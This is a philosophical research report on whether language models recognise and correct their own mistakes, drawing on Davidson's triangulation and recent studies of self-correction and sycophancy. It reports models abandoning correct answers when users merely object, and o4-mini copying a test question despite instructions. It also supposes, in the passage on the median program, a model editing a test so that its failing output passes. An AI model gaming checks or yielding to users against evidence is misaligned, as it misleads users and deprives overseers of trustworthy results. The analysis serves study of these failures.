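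He will press hardest on the cases where the model goes wrong. When Llama-3.1-8B reaches 30 but doesn't say "June", we can find the step where its answer departs from ours. But to call that step a failure, we need to say why the model should have converted 30 to June. We could point to how it converts other totals, or to what its training rewarded. It would also help to know whether the model would treat its answer as wrong if it counted through the same twenty months one at a time.

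## Do language models recognise their own mistakes?

A model that names the wrong month might withdraw its answer after counting through the months one at a time and getting a different result. It might also withdraw the answer because a user asked, "Are you sure?" For Davidson, a speaker shows that she has mastered a word by changing what she says because of further observations, and not just because other people disagree.

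If a model is sensitive to whether its answers are correct, it should revise a wrong answer when given evidence against it and keep a right answer when someone merely disagrees. Researchers need to test both, because a model can pass either test without being sensitive to correctness. A model that repeats whatever the latest message claims will revise its answers when given evidence, and a model that never changes its answers will keep them when someone objects.

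The second prediction needs a qualification, since disagreement can itself be evidence. Suppose users object to 80% of a model's wrong answers but only 20% of its right ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, the probability that it was right, given that a user has objected, is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

so it should usually keep its answer. If it is right only half the time, the same calculation gives 0.20, and it would do well to think again.

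Davidson thinks that thought can't be analysed in simpler terms, so if a model satisfied both predictions, that would be evidence, but not proof, that it grasps the difference between being right and agreeing with others.

### Defining a word and misusing it

A model can't correct itself unless something conflicts with what it wrote. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looks for conflicts between how models define a concept and how they apply it. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then fails to find a rhyme when writing in it. When asked about the result, it says that the words don't rhyme.

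In a test of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. It also misclassified a little over a quarter of ready-made examples, compared with the half it would get wrong by guessing.

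Mancoridis and colleagues argue that nobody who understood these concepts would fail in this way, but they support this with examples and did not test people on the same tasks. The claim seems too strong for some of the concepts, since many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but can't write one. It is more convincing when the task is only to find a word that rhymes.

In a second experiment, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged its own text in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 means a model always agreed with itself and 1 means it did no better than chance, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time.

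These results show inconsistency, but they don't show that the models recognised mistakes, because the later verdict isn't always the better one. In another of the researchers' examples, a Claude model considers how two people at a family reunion are related. The grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other's mother. The model says that the two are third cousins, then rejects this answer when it sees it again. But the first answer was right, because the great-grandchildren of brothers are third cousins. Consistency wouldn't show that a model recognises mistakes either, since someone can make the same mistake consistently, such as always calling hares rabbits.

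### Errors in the model's own text

According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), researchers concluded in 2024 that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. This does not establish that the models could not recognise their errors.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in two different places. In a trivial case, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, and the model explains that it is 2. In the other version, Tsui writes "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's own reply and lets the model continue, and it simply stops there. He measures the difference as a "blind spot":

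$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own text})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's text})}$$

The 14 open-weight models tested, which answered without first reasoning at length, could often correct an error in the user's text but corrected the same error much less often in their own replies. Their average blind spot, meaning the proportional drop in the correction rate, was 64.5%. For example, a model with a blind spot of that size that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's text would recover from only 28.4% of the same errors in its own.

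Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases without "Wait" and 79.3% with it, compared with 89.4% with reasoning on. Tsui traces the difference to training data. In ordinary collections, the typical example answer contains no word such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer to write and read polished answers. When he gave Llama-3.1-8B extra training on 5,306 examples in which such corrections were common, its blind spot in mathematics shrank by 76%, although more than 98% of the examples were about other subjects.

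The models seem to have learned a habit of correcting themselves after certain words. But a model counted as recovering only if it replaced the wrong answer with the right one, so the habit must draw on an ability to work the answer out. A more serious limitation is that every trial contained an error. A child who changes her answer whenever the teacher frowns would seem good at spotting mistakes if the teacher frowned only at wrong answers. To rule out a similar explanation for the models, we would need to know how often "Wait" makes them abandon a right answer.

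Tsui also acknowledges that he planted most of the errors. When he attributed real model errors to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the rest.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied errors that contradicted a model's own answers to other questions. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City answers "Hillary Clinton", though its answers to separate questions about her show that she doesn't fit. The researchers then let the model continue writing to see whether it would take the answer back. Among three small models, the highest rate of taking back such errors was about 26%, and the lowest was 1.5%.

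The researchers next trained a "probe", a simple statistical test applied to a model's internal numbers, to separate right from wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. None of the training examples included a retraction. On the new questions, the probe was poor at predicting whether the model's answer was right but good at predicting whether the model would retract it. When the researchers shifted the internal numbers in the direction associated with wrong answers, the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, in a set that included right ones. Shifting the numbers in the other direction almost eliminated retractions.

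This is the best evidence so far that retracting is more than a verbal habit. These models have an internal assessment of whether an answer is right, and it influences whether they retract the answer. But the assessment is often wrong, which is why they usually don't retract "Hillary Clinton". When Yang and Jia trained the models to retract wrong answers, the models improved mostly because this assessment became more accurate.

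Davidson would still want evidence that the model realises it had itself believed something false, as the man does when he finds no coin in his pocket. The probe detects only whether the model treats an answer as false.

### Checking while working

Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, often interrupt themselves with remarks such as "Wait, that's not right". Tsui found that they had little or no blind spot for their own mistakes. They perform less well after they have reached an answer.

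Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 worked solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked each point where a model reached a possible final answer and called the text between one such answer and the next a "reflection". More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Continuing after the first answer raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

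A good checker would also confirm most answers if most of them were right, so the 90% figure alone doesn't show that models check badly. The small gain in accuracy is more informative. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, even the largest gain would mean that checking corrected a net 3.5 of every 20 wrong answers. But Kang and colleagues counted only what happened after a complete answer. If a model dropped a carry halfway through a sum and fixed it before reaching a total, they would not have counted that as a reflection, though it is the kind of correction we are interested in.

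They also trained two ordinary models on workings that contained either one or six possible answers. Training on six improved accuracy by about four points, almost entirely because the models' first answers were better. So examples of checking can improve a model without teaching it to correct itself.

Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. According to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five corrections were to formatting. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models scored higher on an open-ended task when given a chance to reflect, but 85% of the 567 attempts repeated the same kind of failure. OpenAI's o4-mini chose an existing test question even as it mentioned the instruction not to copy one. *AhaPro* (2026) cites later studies in which some apparent checks did not change the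 result.

The word "Wait" in a model's output is therefore not good evidence that the model has corrected a mistake. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a change of approach counts as a moment of insight only if earlier versions of the model failed at the problem and the model does better when it makes the change than it does on average.

### Evidence and objections

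*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions on four small open-weight models. When a model's answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When its answer was wrong, the model received a reference note with evidence for the correct answer. In another condition, the user presented the same note as an opinion.

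| Model | Gives up a right answer when the user suggests a wrong one | Corrects a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrects it when the note is the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3-8B comes closest to what Davidson's sign requires. The two Llama models gave up right answers when a user merely disagreed more often than they corrected wrong answers when shown evidence. This is roughly what we would expect if they tended to go along with the latest message.

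Llama-3.1-8B gave up correct answers more often on mathematics problems, where it was more reliable, than on obscure facts. It answered 61% of the mathematics problems correctly and gave up 87% of those answers after an objection, while it answered 35% of the questions on obscure facts correctly and gave up 60% of those answers. If the Llama models had yielded because they were right only about half the time and so had good reason to listen to objections, they should have yielded most where they were least reliable. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

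All four models gave less weight to a note when it was presented as the user's opinion. This is reasonable, because a reference work is usually more reliable than a stranger. Similarly, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models are less likely to challenge a false claim if the user attributes it to a textbook rather than a friend. It also found that models challenge false claims less when the user wants information than when the user asks them to check the claim. This is harder to defend, because the claim is equally false in both cases.

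Training doesn't easily separate yielding to unsupported objections from correcting a mistake in response to evidence. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist unsupported objections on a fact-checking task, it yielded 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected itself 54 points less often after seeing a reference note. When they trained it to follow evidence in mathematics, it improved at this by 15 points but also yielded 12 points more often. Training on both together reduced the problem but did not remove it. They also found that many of the same internal components drive both kinds of revision. Some overlap is to be expected because both involve giving up an answer, so this is limited evidence about what prompts the model to do so.

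*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that objections led two other small models from a right answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. We should expect the second pair of figures to be lower, because a bare objection doesn't give the right answer. But if the models had used the objections as a reason to check their work, they ought to have kept more of their right answers.

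The result can also depend on whether researchers ask a model to judge a claim or recommend an action. Guo and Cui (2026) wrote 36 scenarios for *BeliefScope*, such as one about whether a patient should receive antibiotics. They varied separately whether a model received a relevant fact and whether somebody pressed for a particular conclusion, then scored how far its answer moved towards that conclusion on a scale from −1 to 1. When Qwen3-8B had to say whether it supported a claim, evidence moved its answer more than pressure did (0.35 against 0.12). When it had to recommend an action, pressure moved its answer by 0.18 and evidence by −0.04.

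Holding firm can also be misleading, because a model that doesn't give in to pressure may still be influenced by it. When Guo and Cui told Gemma3-12B to resist pressure, its probability estimates moved less in the direction people were pressing for, but they moved more overall, partly in the opposite direction.

Larger models appear to hold their positions more firmly. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that on moral questions, the more capable models largely kept their position even when every other participant in a discussion opposed it. People disagree about the right answers to such questions, so we can't tell how much of this firmness was justified. Three of the five more capable models were also more confident when they had one ally and two opponents than when everyone agreed with them, which is hard to explain as a response to evidence.

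A model's tone is a poor guide to whether it has changed its position. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), models responding to flat denials such as "This is completely false" validated the user in 85% of their replies but kept their original claim in 65%. Developers now measure this kind of excessive agreeableness. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's audit, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. But the audit measures excessive praise, agreement and apology, so a model that ignored good evidence could still get a good score.

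### The real thing or an imitation?

One can argue that trained self-correction is genuine, since children also learn from other people to check their sums. On this view, whether a correction is genuine depends on what makes the model revise its answer now. In Yang and Jia's experiments, a model's internal assessment of its answer influenced whether it retracted the answer, and in Tsui's, models went on to find the right answer. Developers also reward reasoning models for solving problems that a program can check. Replacing a wrong total with a right one improves the score, whereas retracting for show does not, so on Millikan's account the function of retracting could be to get the answer right.

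A critic will reply that a model trained on human writing would produce retractions whether or not it recognised its mistakes, because people often write "Wait, that's wrong". Models' corrections also depend on factors unrelated to the truth, such as whose message contains the error. Training a model to resist objections can make it worse at following evidence, as we would expect if it had learned when to give in rather than when it was wrong. A model can also describe a method of adding that it didn't use, so when it says it made a mistake, that may not be what led it to change its answer.

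Some of these complaints apply to people too. Writers miss slips in their own work that they would notice in someone else's, and people who are right often give in to a majority that is wrong. These failures show only that people are imperfectly sensitive to their mistakes. Much of the checking that reasoning models do after they have an answer may plausibly be imitation, but imitation doesn't explain Yang and Jia's results. At least some models sometimes distinguish their wrong answers from right ones and respond to the difference, which is what holding oneself to a standard requires.

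It is less clear that the standard is truth. In most of these experiments, the right answer is also the one the model's trainers would have approved of. The two can differ on popular misconceptions, such as the one about goldfish, and the models that Ma and colleagues tested did much worse on these. After reading a reference note, they corrected between 59% and 68% of their wrong answers about obscure facts, but only 7% to 17% on questions designed around misconceptions. The notes may explain part of this difference. For the obscure facts, each note was the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article on the question's subject, while the researchers had to assemble the notes on misconceptions from longer pages, where the answer may have been less plain.

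## Can users or other machines be the second party for a language model?

A language model that takes back a wrong answer usually does so in conversation with somebody. Davidson held that a creature can have the idea of being wrong only if it has interacted with another creature about things they both respond to. He thought that a typed conversation leaves out most of what matters in such interaction, so popular models may not meet this condition even though they exchange messages with millions of people.

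Davidson mentions machines in "Externalisms" while describing an animal that has never interacted with others in the relevant way. Such an animal could cope with endless situations and learn from them, and he remarks that familiar machines show how this is possible without thought. We say that a machine "discriminates" colours because its reactions seem similar to us when the colours do. Davidson thinks the machine is reacting appropriately, which is different from judging. If a fruit-sorting machine drops a red plastic ball in with the apples, on his view it has not taken the ball for an apple, because it doesn't take anything for an apple.

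### What a terminal hides

Davidson's essay *Turing's Test* simplifies the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Davidson's interrogator talks to a single object and has to decide whether it thinks.

Suppose the object writes good English and its answers fit the questions. Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and that thought must be responsible for the answers, but he asks whose thought it is. Even if nobody is secretly typing, a programmer who understands English may have settled how the words connect with things, and then given the object only connections between words. In that case the answers have the meaning the programmer gave them, but the object doesn't mean anything by them.

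The interrogator can't rule this out, because the terminal hides how the object's words depend on the things they seem to be about. Davidson accepts relying on outward evidence, but he thinks the interrogator gets too little of it. The interrogator needs to watch the object respond to things he can observe himself. The object's body therefore matters, but not what it is made of. If Davidson's best friend turned out to be made of silicon, Davidson would change his mind about what people can be made of and still think of his friend as a person.

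Even a machine that can watch the world might not mean what we mean by a word. Davidson imagines a man who has never met a dog but learned the word "dog" from encounters with "cogs", which look exactly like dogs but are a different kind of creature. When he finally sees a dog, he says "That's a dog", just as we would, but he is mistaken because his word applies to cogs. His dispositions match ours, but his past gives his word a different meaning. Similarly, a computer with sensors might say "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range, only because somebody programmed it to. Davidson thinks a computer that has never experienced a dog can't mean dog by the word.

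The appeal to history explains why people can understand each other through a terminal. Two strangers who correspond by letter share only the text, but each learned to use words elsewhere, among people and things. A language model did not learn words this way.

A language model does have a past of another kind. It acquired its connections between words from text, much of it by people who had seen dogs, whereas in Davidson's story the connections are programmed by hand. In a companion essay, *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson writes that a thought about squid must "somehow" trace back causally to squid. If Koch is right that models inherit reference from their training text, a model's word "squid" meets this condition. But Davidson also says that an artefact must itself have learned from causal interactions with the world. People who have never seen a squid still learned words such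 as "fish" and "wet" in front of fish and wet things, whereas a model trained only on text has learned no words that way.

Another of his objections applies less well to current language models. He pointed out that a computer could tell you when a flight leaves Turin without knowing what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He meant only the computers he knew about, and he thought it would be easy enough to add such information. A current language model can answer thousands of questions about flights, Turin and Tuesdays. Someone can still deny that the model knows what it is talking about, but can no longer argue this from the absence of so much surrounding information.

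People might supply a language model's standard of correctness by treating its words as English and correcting it when it misuses them, which would avoid the question of history. Verheggen rejects the same proposal about human speakers because she thinks a speaker who can't herself tell correct uses from incorrect ones is no better than an automaton.

This remark describes what would make a speaker like an automaton, but it doesn't imply that every machine is an automaton. It implies that even a million users who correct a model are only holding it to a standard that isn't its own, unless the model also distinguishes correct from incorrect uses. Verheggen adds that a speaker must sometimes draw this distinction in what other people say. A model's objection to a user's misuse of a word would therefore count toward meeting this requirement, provided that the model objected because the word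 was wrong.

### Four kinds of company

Davidson's account of triangulation, with Verheggen's addition about disagreement, asks for the following:

1. There is an object or event to which both parties have access.
2. Each of them responds to it in a regular way.
3. Each also responds to the other's responses.
4. They can disagree about it and settle the matter in a way that doesn't depend on the mere say of either.

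Suppose a woman writes to a text-only model that there is a heron by her pond. She mentions that it is white with yellow feet, and the model replies that it is more likely an egret. They disagree, and each responds to what the other has written, but only she can see the bird. If she then writes that its feet were black after all, the model has only her word for it. They lack a shared object, so the model can't help settle the dispute by looking.

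There is an exception when the text itself is the object. If a user pastes in a poem and calls it a sonnet, the model can reply that it has only thirteen lines, and she can count them again. Davidson complained that Kripke's examples from arithmetic gave learner and teacher nothing they could both perceive. The user and the model can both examine a poem on a screen, though Davidson might not have called what the model does perceiving.

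Even here, the user may settle the matter by insisting. The model may agree that there are fourteen lines, for example, because she keeps saying so. The Llama models that Ma and colleagues tested usually gave up a right answer when a user merely suggested a wrong one.

Corrections made in a conversation also tend not to last beyond it. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton describes a user who tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. The model apologises and agrees, but may say "Sydney" again in a new conversation. Leighton concludes that no genuine revision occurred. That doesn't seem to follow, since a man with amnesia can accept a correction in the evening and forget it by morning. But a model that keeps nothing from its conversations can't use them to build up the kind of history that Davidson requires.

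Human raters do have a lasting effect on the model, because training on their preferences changes its weights. But they are otherwise less suited than users to be the second party. A rater who prefers one answer about goldfish to another may never have kept a goldfish, and the model has no access to any, so the two have no shared object to respond to. The model also has no way to question the verdict or otherwise respond to the rater, because the training program only makes the preferred answer more likely. The rater's verdict therefore settles every disagreement.

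A defender could reply that children begin much the same way. According to *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that experienced speakers pass on the rules of language by reinforcing what learners do. Learners conform to the rules before they recognise them as rules, while experienced speakers can state the rules and use them to criticise others. Davidson agrees that a beginner starts with conditioning. But the rater conditions text to text, whereas the child's teacher conditions sounds to *sights*, and the child can see both the cow and the teacher's reaction to it.

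A model with a camera and a robot body is much better placed. Suppose a cook asks it for the green bowl. The robot hands her one that looked green under the kitchen lamp, and she says it is blue. Either of them can carry it to the window and look again, and either might be right. This arrangement can meet every condition on the list. It doesn't matter much that a camera is unlike an eye, since Davidson points out that blind people perceive the same things as sighted people by other means.

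He would still ask how the robot came to use "green" as it does. If engineers attached the camera yesterday to a model trained on text, the robot is like the computer programmed to say "That's a dog". If it has worked in the kitchen for months, and its use of the word now depends on what it saw there and on its disputes with the cook, there is much less to object to. For that, the robot would have to learn from the disputes, not just respond to each one as it arises.

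Designers will usually want the robot to obey the cook, but that needn't make her the only authority on colours. Verheggen's condition concerns what settles the question about the colour, and the robot can disagree with the cook about that while following her orders. For example, it can hand over the bowl she points to and still report that it is blue.

Running a program gives a model something to be wrong about, even with no one else involved. Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the median of a list, which is the middle value once the numbers are in order. It leaves out the sorting step, so for the list 3, 1, 2 the program returns 1 instead of 2. That result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the computer that runs the program has no view about medians and doesn't respond to anything the model claims about them, so the model still lacks a second party, as Arthur does with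 his metal.

As with Arthur, it is also unclear which rule was being followed. The program returned the middle item of the list as it stood, as its code requires. This is a failure only under a test that requires 2, and somebody had to write that test. If a person wrote it, the standard may be only hers. If the model wrote it, the model can remove the failure by changing the test to require 1.

The case is stronger if a programmer also reads the output. She and the model both have the program's result, which is 1. She suggests that the program reads the list incorrectly, and the model replies that the numbers are out of order. They add a line that sorts the numbers and run the program again. They now have a shared object, responses to it and to each other, and a way of finding out which explanation was right. This is probably the closest a model without a body comes to linguistic triangulation,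 though it covers only words such as "median" and "sorted".

That limit may matter less than it seems. Verheggen requires a speaker to have triangulated on some of the things she can talk about, not all of them. So a model's word "goldfish" isn't meaningless merely because the model has never responded to a goldfish together with someone else. But Verheggen also requires that such exchanges helped to fix what the speaker's words mean. If a model's use of words was already settled before its first exchange with a programmer, their exchanges came too late to do that. They would have to be part of its training, or the model would have to keep learning after its release.

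### Models that agree on a letter

The second party might also be another model. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of the same model play a game. They did this with four models, three from Meta's Llama family and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At each step, the program picked two copies at random, and each chose one of ten letters as a "name". Both scores went up if the letters matched and down if they didn't.

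Each agent received a record of its last five games, with both players' choices and its own score. The prompt described the rules but didn't mention the wider population. Nothing rewarded the agents for reaching a general agreement, and with 276 possible pairs, the same two agents rarely met twice in quick succession. If they had chosen at random, they would have matched in one game in ten.

All the populations nevertheless settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did so by about round 15, while Llama-2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did agents choosing from all 26 letters. The agents' early behaviour helps to explain this. Ashery and colleagues report that in one two-letter version, agents that matched their first partner kept the same letter 99.4% of the time, while those that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time.

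The agents' biases helped determine which letter won. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on "A", which most of them also preferred before they had played anybody. Populations also favoured some letters even when single agents showed no significant preference at the start; the bias appeared once the agents had a history. In one version with the letters M and Q, an agent that had failed to match in both its games chose M 84.8% of the time after one particular sequence of plays. When the researchers swapped the letters throughout that sequence, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time, whereas an agent that treated the letters as interchangeable would have chosen Q 84.8% of the time.

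The researchers also tried to overturn a settled convention by adding agents that always played the other letter. When there were more than a certain number of these agents, all the others switched to their letter, while smaller numbers left the population mixed. It took a larger minority to displace a letter that populations tended to favour.

These agents do more than Davidson's sunflowers, which all turn to face the sun but don't respond to one another. The agents respond to one another and change what they do after a mismatch. But unlike the sunflowers, they have no shared object to respond to. The letters are called names but don't name anything, so there is nothing for the agents to agree or disagree about. When one plays M and the other plays Q, neither has made a mistake about anything. Similarly, when two people meet in a corridor and step to the same side, each would have done better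 to move differently, but neither was wrong about which side was the right one.

The population as a whole could not be wrong either, because whichever letter wins becomes the correct one to play. Wright offered this thin notion of correctness on behalf of communities, and it suits a greeting or a piece of slang well enough. The agents also do less than the adults in Kripke's community. None of them corrects a partner or refuses to play with one that keeps getting it "wrong", and when enough agents keep playing Q, the others switch to it.

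The university City St George's announced the study in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, which quotes Baronchelli as saying that AI now "negotiates, aligns, and sometimes disagrees over shared behaviours, just like us". The experiment shows that the agents align. But they could not negotiate, because they exchanged only single letters, and a mismatch between letters is not in itself a disagreement.

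Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also denies that the agents formed norms. He says they produced stable patterns, which can count as norms only if people take them up as norms. But he would say this of any population of machines, whatever they did. The missing object gives a more specific reason to deny that these agents formed norms. Suppose the agents saw photographs and had come to use M for mugs and Q for jugs. An agent that said "M" when the handle of a jug hid its spout would be departing from how it and the others treated jugs. A partner with a better photograph could object, and a third photograph might show which of them was right.

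If the partner is a copy of the same model, the two are likely to share any error that comes from their training, because they differ only in the input they have received since the game began. Similarly, two Ruths who both drop the carry in long sums would agree on 3,274 and never discover the mistake. Copies can catch each other's slips and bad viewpoints, but a different model, or a person, is more likely to expose the errors they share.

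### Who can be held to what they say?

Fenoglio thinks no arrangement of this kind could be enough. He argues that in any exchange between a person and a language model, the person does all the correcting. People decide whether the output is correct and answer for what happens when someone acts on it, and the output counts for nothing until people take it up. On this view, an output can be wrong, but the mistake isn't the model's, because the model never committed itself to anything. The same would be true of a more capable model, but people would forget it more easily.

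Fenoglio bases this partly on Brandom, for whom speakers keep score of one another's commitments. He says that having commitments depends on one's position in a practice, where one has to be open to challenge and sanctions, and bear the consequences. No behaviour could therefore show that a model has commitments, including the behaviour Brandom's account seemed to give us to look for, such as giving reasons when asked or challenging others' claims. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

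This makes Fenoglio's view hard to test. He also holds, as a consequence of it, that an output no person ever reads has no standing in communication, and this is hard to accept. Suppose two models work on a program overnight, and no person reads their exchange. One proposes a change, the other rejects it because it breaks a test, and the first withdraws it. The rejection determined which program was there in the morning, and there was a good reason for it. Fenoglio could reply that the reason counts as good only because people want the program to work. The program's purpose may depend on people in this way, but that doesn't show that the models weren't responding to reasons.

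Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, reaches a similar conclusion about the models of 2023 with a different argument. *Nature* and two bodies that advise journal editors had refused to accept ChatGPT as an author because they held that it can't take responsibility for what it writes, even if it can contribute to science. Sambrotta replies that the ability to contribute can't be separated from the ability to take responsibility. On his account, using language means following rules about what implies what, and only someone whom others can hold responsible can follow rules. Holding someone responsible requires being able to teach them by penalizing their mistakes. Sambrotta argues that machines can't appreciate punishment or reward, so nobody can yet hold them responsible, though perhaps that will change.

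His argument conflates learning from correction with minding it. Training already makes a model less likely to give answers that raters dislike, whether or not anything in the model minds. Even if a model could suffer, that wouldn't give it a standard, just as, on Davidson's view, fear of punishment doesn't give a person one. The capacity to suffer may well matter to whether it makes sense to blame a machine, but that is a different question from whether the machine has misused a word.

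Leighton thinks that philosophers reach different verdicts on language models because they start from different theories of meaning. If meaning something requires an intention that the speaker wants the audience to recognise, as the philosopher Paul Grice held, Leighton thinks that models mean nothing. If it requires causal connections with things, or a function like the ones Millikan describes, even philosophers who accept the theory disagree about whether models qualify. If it requires only taking part in a practice of inference and correction, models already do that. For example, when a user who has asked about Paris explains that she meant Paris, Texas, the model changes its answer and the conversation succeeds.

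Leighton therefore calls models *norm-sensitive*, meaning that they adjust to norms, but denies that they are *norm-responsible*, meaning that they recognise themselves as bound by those norms. He treats this as a difference in kind. But holding oneself to a standard, as this report has described it, falls between the two. A model that takes back an answer because it registers the answer as wrong, as in Yang and Jia's experiments, does more than adjust to the user, and it may do so without conceiving of itself as bound by a norm.

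Some philosophers think the search for a second party starts from the wrong theory of meaning. Janović and Babič examine the idea that the success of language models supports a "use theory" of meaning, in particular Horwich's. On his theory, a word means what it does because speakers regularly accept certain sentences containing it in certain circumstances. Speakers don't need any special inner state, and the regularities are not themselves normative. If a model uses "table" enough like everyone else does, it would seem to mean table by the word, even if it has never settled a disagreement with anyone.

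A text-only model uses words only partly as we do. As Janović and Babič explain, Sellars distinguished moves within language, such as going from "It has been raining" to "The streets are wet", from the transitions into language and out of it. A person says "cable car" on seeing one, and steps off the tracks on hearing "Beware, cable car!" A text-only model can make the moves within language, but it can't see the cable car or get out of its way. Use theorists of Sellars's kind concentrate on the moves within language, so they may not think this matters much. But Horwich's formula mentions the *circumstances* in which speakers accept a sentence, and for "That's a cable car" these surely include whether there is a cable car in front of them. So on his theory too, there is a stronger case that the robot in the kitchen means what we do by "bowl" than that a model that has only read about bowls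 does.

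## What would a normative check on a machine's use of a term require?

Before relying on the kitchen robot, someone might want to check whether it uses "bowl" correctly. An *agreement check* compares the robot's uses with how other people use the word. A *consistency check* compares them with the robot's own other uses. A *normative check* compares them with a standard to which the robot is answerable, so that if it fails, the mistake is its own. ("Normative" only has to mean here that some uses are correct and others incorrect, so we can leave aside whether meaning also creates obligations.)

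Researchers who test language models mostly check for agreement or consistency. A model can pass both checks without having any standard of its own.

### Agreement and consistency

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) turns agreement into a definition of error. Suppose a customer asks Air Canada's chatbot about refunds for bereavement travel. Someone who read the company's policy documents would learn certain things from them, and if the chatbot's answer includes anything else, it has failed. If *h* is the question, the definition is

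$$\text{Failure}(h) \iff \text{there is a } p \text{ in } P_{\text{AI}}(h) \text{ that is not in } P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

where the two sets contain what the model tells the customer and what a person would get from reliable sources.

An airline has good reason to use this rule, but as a general definition of error it treats a true discovery as an error if nobody could have found it in existing sources, and it accepts any falsehood those sources contain. It also assumes that the model's words mean the same as the sources' words.

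Allen and Groth (2025), in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, tested that assumption on nine models in July 2024. They took 250 statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked each model whether they were true, given the opening of a related Wikipedia article. The models rejected between 10% and 50% of them. GPT-4o then read their explanations and judged whether each disagreement was about the meaning of a word. It attributed 219 of the nine models' 554 rejections, or about 40%, to meaning. In one, Claude 3 Haiku denied that chocolate is "made from" sugar, on the grounds that sugar is not a primary ingredient.

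If that figure is roughly right, an agreement check may count many differences in meaning as factual errors. But Claude also said that the article didn't mention sugar as a material, so it may have been keeping to the text. Allen and Groth acknowledge that nobody checked GPT-4o's judgements and that some of these cases may be errors of other kinds.

A consistency check doesn't need a database of right answers. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something that met a condition and then to judge whether it did. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer it. In another, Gemini 2.5 chose the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example, listed several of its attributes, and then denied that the line had all of them.

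Mancoridis and Hitzig also measured how often each model repeated medical errors that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them. On a consistency scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a score 0.2 higher went with about 25% higher odds of repeating an error, after adjusting for the models' medical knowledge. We should treat this result cautiously because it depends on differences among only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict errors. Much of the association also came from one test of whether a model endorses its own answers when it has explained them incompletely. A model that endorses whatever it reads would do well on this test without applying any concept consistently.

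Imagine a program that sorts recipes by copying the label printed above each one. The publisher employs careful experts, so the program's labels always match theirs, and it gives the same recipe the same label every time. If a printer puts "vegetarian" above a bacon pie by mistake, the program will copy that label, which is what its designer built it to do. Nothing in the program depends on what is in the pie, so it is hard to see how the label could be a mistake about the pie by the program's own standard.

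A system can also fail these checks and still have a standard. A speaker who notices a common error will disagree with other people, and one who corrects herself will be inconsistent with what she said before.

### What the checker needs

A normative check has to meet at least five requirements.

1. The checker must fix the standard before giving a verdict. Otherwise she can always find some rule that makes the answers correct, as quus does for "5", and whatever seems right to her will be right.
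2. The test must include cases on which rival standards disagree. Everyone agrees that a green salad is vegetarian and a beef stew isn't, so neither shows which standard a system is following.
3. The checker needs a way to tell a slip, a stable misuse and a different meaning apart. A system that repeatedly departs from its own standard is misusing the word, while one that means something else by it may be using it correctly.
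4. There must be evidence that the system responds to the standard and not to the checker. Without it, she can't distinguish a system that recognises its mistakes from a child who changes her answer whenever the teacher frowns.
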